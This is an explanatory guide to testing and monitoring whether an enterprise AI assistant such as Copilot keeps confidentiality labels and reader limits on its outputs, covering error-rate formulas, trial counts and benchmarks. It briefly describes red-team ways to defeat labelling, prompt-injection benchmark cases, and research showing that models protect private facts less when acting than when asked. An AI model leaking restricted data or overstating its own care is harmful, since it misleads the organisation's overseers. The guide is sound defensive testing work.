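The shortcut can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are met at once. The January fault required a blocked label, one of two mail folders and Copilot Chat. A test that combined Sent Items with Copilot Chat might have used a General email, which the policy allowed anyway. The company should therefore test its blocks separately, using only labels that the policy is supposed to block.

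### Running the test

1. Put the documents in place and label them the way employees would. Run the tests from accounts with ordinary employees' permissions, not an administrator's.
2. Before turning on a block, ask a question whose answer contains the planted fact. Bertram recommends this baseline. Without it, a tester can't distinguish a working block from a search that failed to find the file.
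3. Turn on the block and repeat the question until the fact disappears. If it never does, the block has failed.
4. Run the tests in the matrix, and save every output with the date and the version of the software.
5. Look for the planted facts in the text, titles and links.
6. Read the label stored in each new file. If the label limits who may read the file, try to open it from each test account.
7. Copy, export and forward some of the outputs, then check them again.

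The third step can take days. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) describes new policies that had no effect for days, although Microsoft's portal showed that they had been fully distributed. A company that tested on the first day would have recorded failures that later disappeared, and one that relied on the portal would have thought it was protected too early.

The sixth step relies on the stored label, not on the model's statement about it, because models' answers about privacy are a poor guide to what they do. Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked models whether it was acceptable to share the private facts in a task, and separately had them carry out the task. These are the shares of tasks in which each model protected the facts:

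| Model | When asked | When acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 75% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 88% |

Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that asking models often makes them look more careful than they are. Their comparison seems to list task-completion scores where it should list privacy scores. The last column above uses the privacy scores from their main results, which support the conclusion for the GPT models but not for the Llama models. All five models are now old, but a company that can read the label has no reason to rely on a newer model's answers instead.

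### Four measures

The test should produce four figures:

```
missed-label rate    = outputs with too low a label
                       ÷ outputs whose correct label is above the lowest

over-labelling rate  = outputs with too restrictive a label
                       ÷ outputs whose correct label is below the highest

blocked-task rate    = permitted tasks that fail only when the controls are on
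                       ÷ permitted tasks that succeed when they are off

approval rate        = approval requests ÷ completed tasks
```

The missed-label rate is calculated only over outputs that should be restricted, because a General text can't get too low a label. Suppose the company tests 1,000 outputs, of which 100 should be restricted, and 5 of those 100 get too low a label. The missed-label rate is 5%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 0.5% and make the system look ten times better.

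A reader list can be too permissive and too restrictive at the same time. If only Ana and Ben should read a briefing, the list {Ana, Ben, Dev} is too permissive and {Ana} is too restrictive. The list {Ana, Dev} counts toward both rates because it admits Dev and excludes Ben.

The company also has to decide which label counts as correct. Under an inheritance policy, a summary of the memo that mentions only the date of the board meeting should be labeled Highly Confidential, even though its content is General. Scoring each output against both the inherited label and the label that fits its content shows whether a bad result comes from the software or from the policy.

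The last two figures show how much the protection interferes with employees' work. A system could keep its missed-label rate low by refusing most requests or by asking Ben to approve every sentence.

### How many trials

A fault like the one in January probably occurs every time someone meets the conditions for it, so one test in Sent Items would find it, but repeated tests in the Inbox would not. Other failures happen at random, for example because a search returns different files or a model words its answer differently, so measuring them takes repeated trials.

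If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05     →     p ≈ 0.01
```

So if 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 1%. A few failures raise the limit:

| Failures in 300 trials | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
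|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A limit of 1% may not be good enough. If the company writes 10,000 restricted summaries a year, up to about 100 could still have too low a label. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The limit also applies only to the full mix of tasks. If 60 of the 300 trials were translations and none failed, the limit for translations alone is about 5%.

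Similar trials provide less evidence. Xu and colleagues point out that inputs to the same prompt template tend to be missed together, so they calculate their error rate per place in a program that calls a model. Suppose the company runs ten prompts 30 times each with small changes in wording. If each prompt either always works or always fails, the 300 runs count as only ten trials, and seeing no failures supports an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate.

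### Why attackers are different

These limits apply only if nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. A system that fails once in 200 ordinary requests has a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. Someone who can try 200 independent requests against it has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. A skilled attacker can do much better by looking for a wording that works every time, which random trials may never include.

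Running a list of known attacks doesn't solve the problem. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AgentDojo* that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but is still weak. They call for adaptive attacks, designed with the defence in mind. When they test several attacks on the same case, they sometimes count it as a success for the attacker if any one attack works.

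The company could ask someone who knows how its labelling works to try to defeat it. That person might paste restricted text into an unlabelled file, spread a question over several requests, or ask the model to rewrite the memo as a poem in Finnish. The company should report the share of secrets the tester obtained by any method, along with the time and number of attempts allowed.

### What public benchmarks measure

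AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal. It measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker succeeds. Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated mailboxes and accounts, because an attack that fools the agent might also fool a judge model.

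AgentDojo's data has no confidentiality labels. A leak counts against the agent when it is the attacker's goal, such as when an injected instruction asks for a security code. But if an agent put the budget into a summary for the wrong colleague with no attack involved, all three measures might stay the same.

AgentDAM tests whether an agent accidentally reveals private facts that its task doesn't require. Each of its 246 tasks gives the agent a conversation or document that contains both those facts and the information it needs, and GPT-4o judges whether the agent revealed any of the private facts. The benchmark also measures task completion, but it has no label levels or reader lists and doesn't check what label the agent's text carries.

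Three other benchmarks test related abilities, but none scores the label on a summary. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) tests whether a model respects users' access rights when it answers questions about company data. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) labels 129,821 Enron emails by sensitivity, mostly using a trained model, and scores search results. TaintBench scores whether information from a source reached a sink. *Contextual Candour* (2026) reports that no existing benchmark combined records containing several levels of sensitivity with permissions for each type of information.

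Xu and colleagues came closer to testing whether summaries keep the right labels. They replayed 120 steps of an agent's work on AgentDojo and checked, for 517 pairs of an input and a tool call, whether the input's label belonged on the call. Sightline, the system they tested, removed half of the unnecessary labels, with an average miss rate of 3.9%. Their test measures both unnecessary and missing labels, but on tool calls rather than stored summaries.

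A company could build the missing test on AgentDojo, which lets people add their own tasks. The company would have to label the simulated documents, give each task an expected label, and write code that compares the expected label with the one on the agent's output.

### Monitoring after launch

Testers label their test documents, but many real files have no label, so the company should track label coverage, the share of source files that have a label. Coverage of the files that the assistant actually opens matters more than coverage of everything in storage, and the company can sample those files from the assistant's logs. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen files have no label, the true unlabeled share is probably between 7% and 15%.

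An overall coverage figure can hide whole groups of unlabelled files. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) explains that a default label for a SharePoint library misses files that were there before an administrator set it, unless someone edits them. A new policy can label these older files, but each company can have only one, covering at most ten sites. *Legacy Microsoft Office Files Processed by Auto-Labelling* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft's automatic labelling didn't support the old DOC, XLS and PPT formats until recently. The company should break down its coverage figure by site, file age and format.

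High coverage doesn't mean that the labels are right, because a company can reach 100% by labelling every file General. To check accuracy, someone has to read a sample of the files, as US government inspectors did in their audit of classified documents. The inspectors had no commercial interest in labelling software, but their error rate describes markings at a few agencies and can't substitute for a measure of a company's coverage.

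Permissions need the same attention as labels. John (2026) notes in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can open far more files than anyone intended, because of old group memberships and sites shared with the whole company. If Emma has been given access to the budget by mistake, Copilot can summarise it for her even if it labels the summary correctly.

An override happens when someone changes a label that the software chose. If employees lower a third of all inherited labels, the labels may be too high, or people may be evading them. The owners of the sources can review a sample of the overrides to find out which. A low override rate is also ambiguous, since employees may have given up on correcting labels or may not know that they can.

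To detect label creep, the company can record the share of new texts that get the top label each month. It should compare texts of the same kind, such as Friday briefings, because a real acquisition also produces more Highly Confidential documents. If the share rises while reviewers find no change in the content, labels are drifting upwards. A fall in the average number of permitted readers can reveal the same drift in reader lists.

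The company should repeat its tests after every relevant update, including ones it didn't ask for. In October 2026, Microsoft extended the label setting that blocks content analysis to cover all content analysis features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to WindowsForum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026). The change applied automatically to existing labels, so test results from September could already be out of date. Because the change made the block stricter, a test that checked only for leaks wouldn't have detected it.

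Past failures make good permanent tests. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes seven tasks that recreate mistakes from earlier runs. In one, a user urges the agent to post a customer's confidential deal in a Slack channel shared with a partner. The invented company could start with the January fault. It could keep one labelled email in Sent Items and another in Drafts, and have software query Copilot about both every morning.
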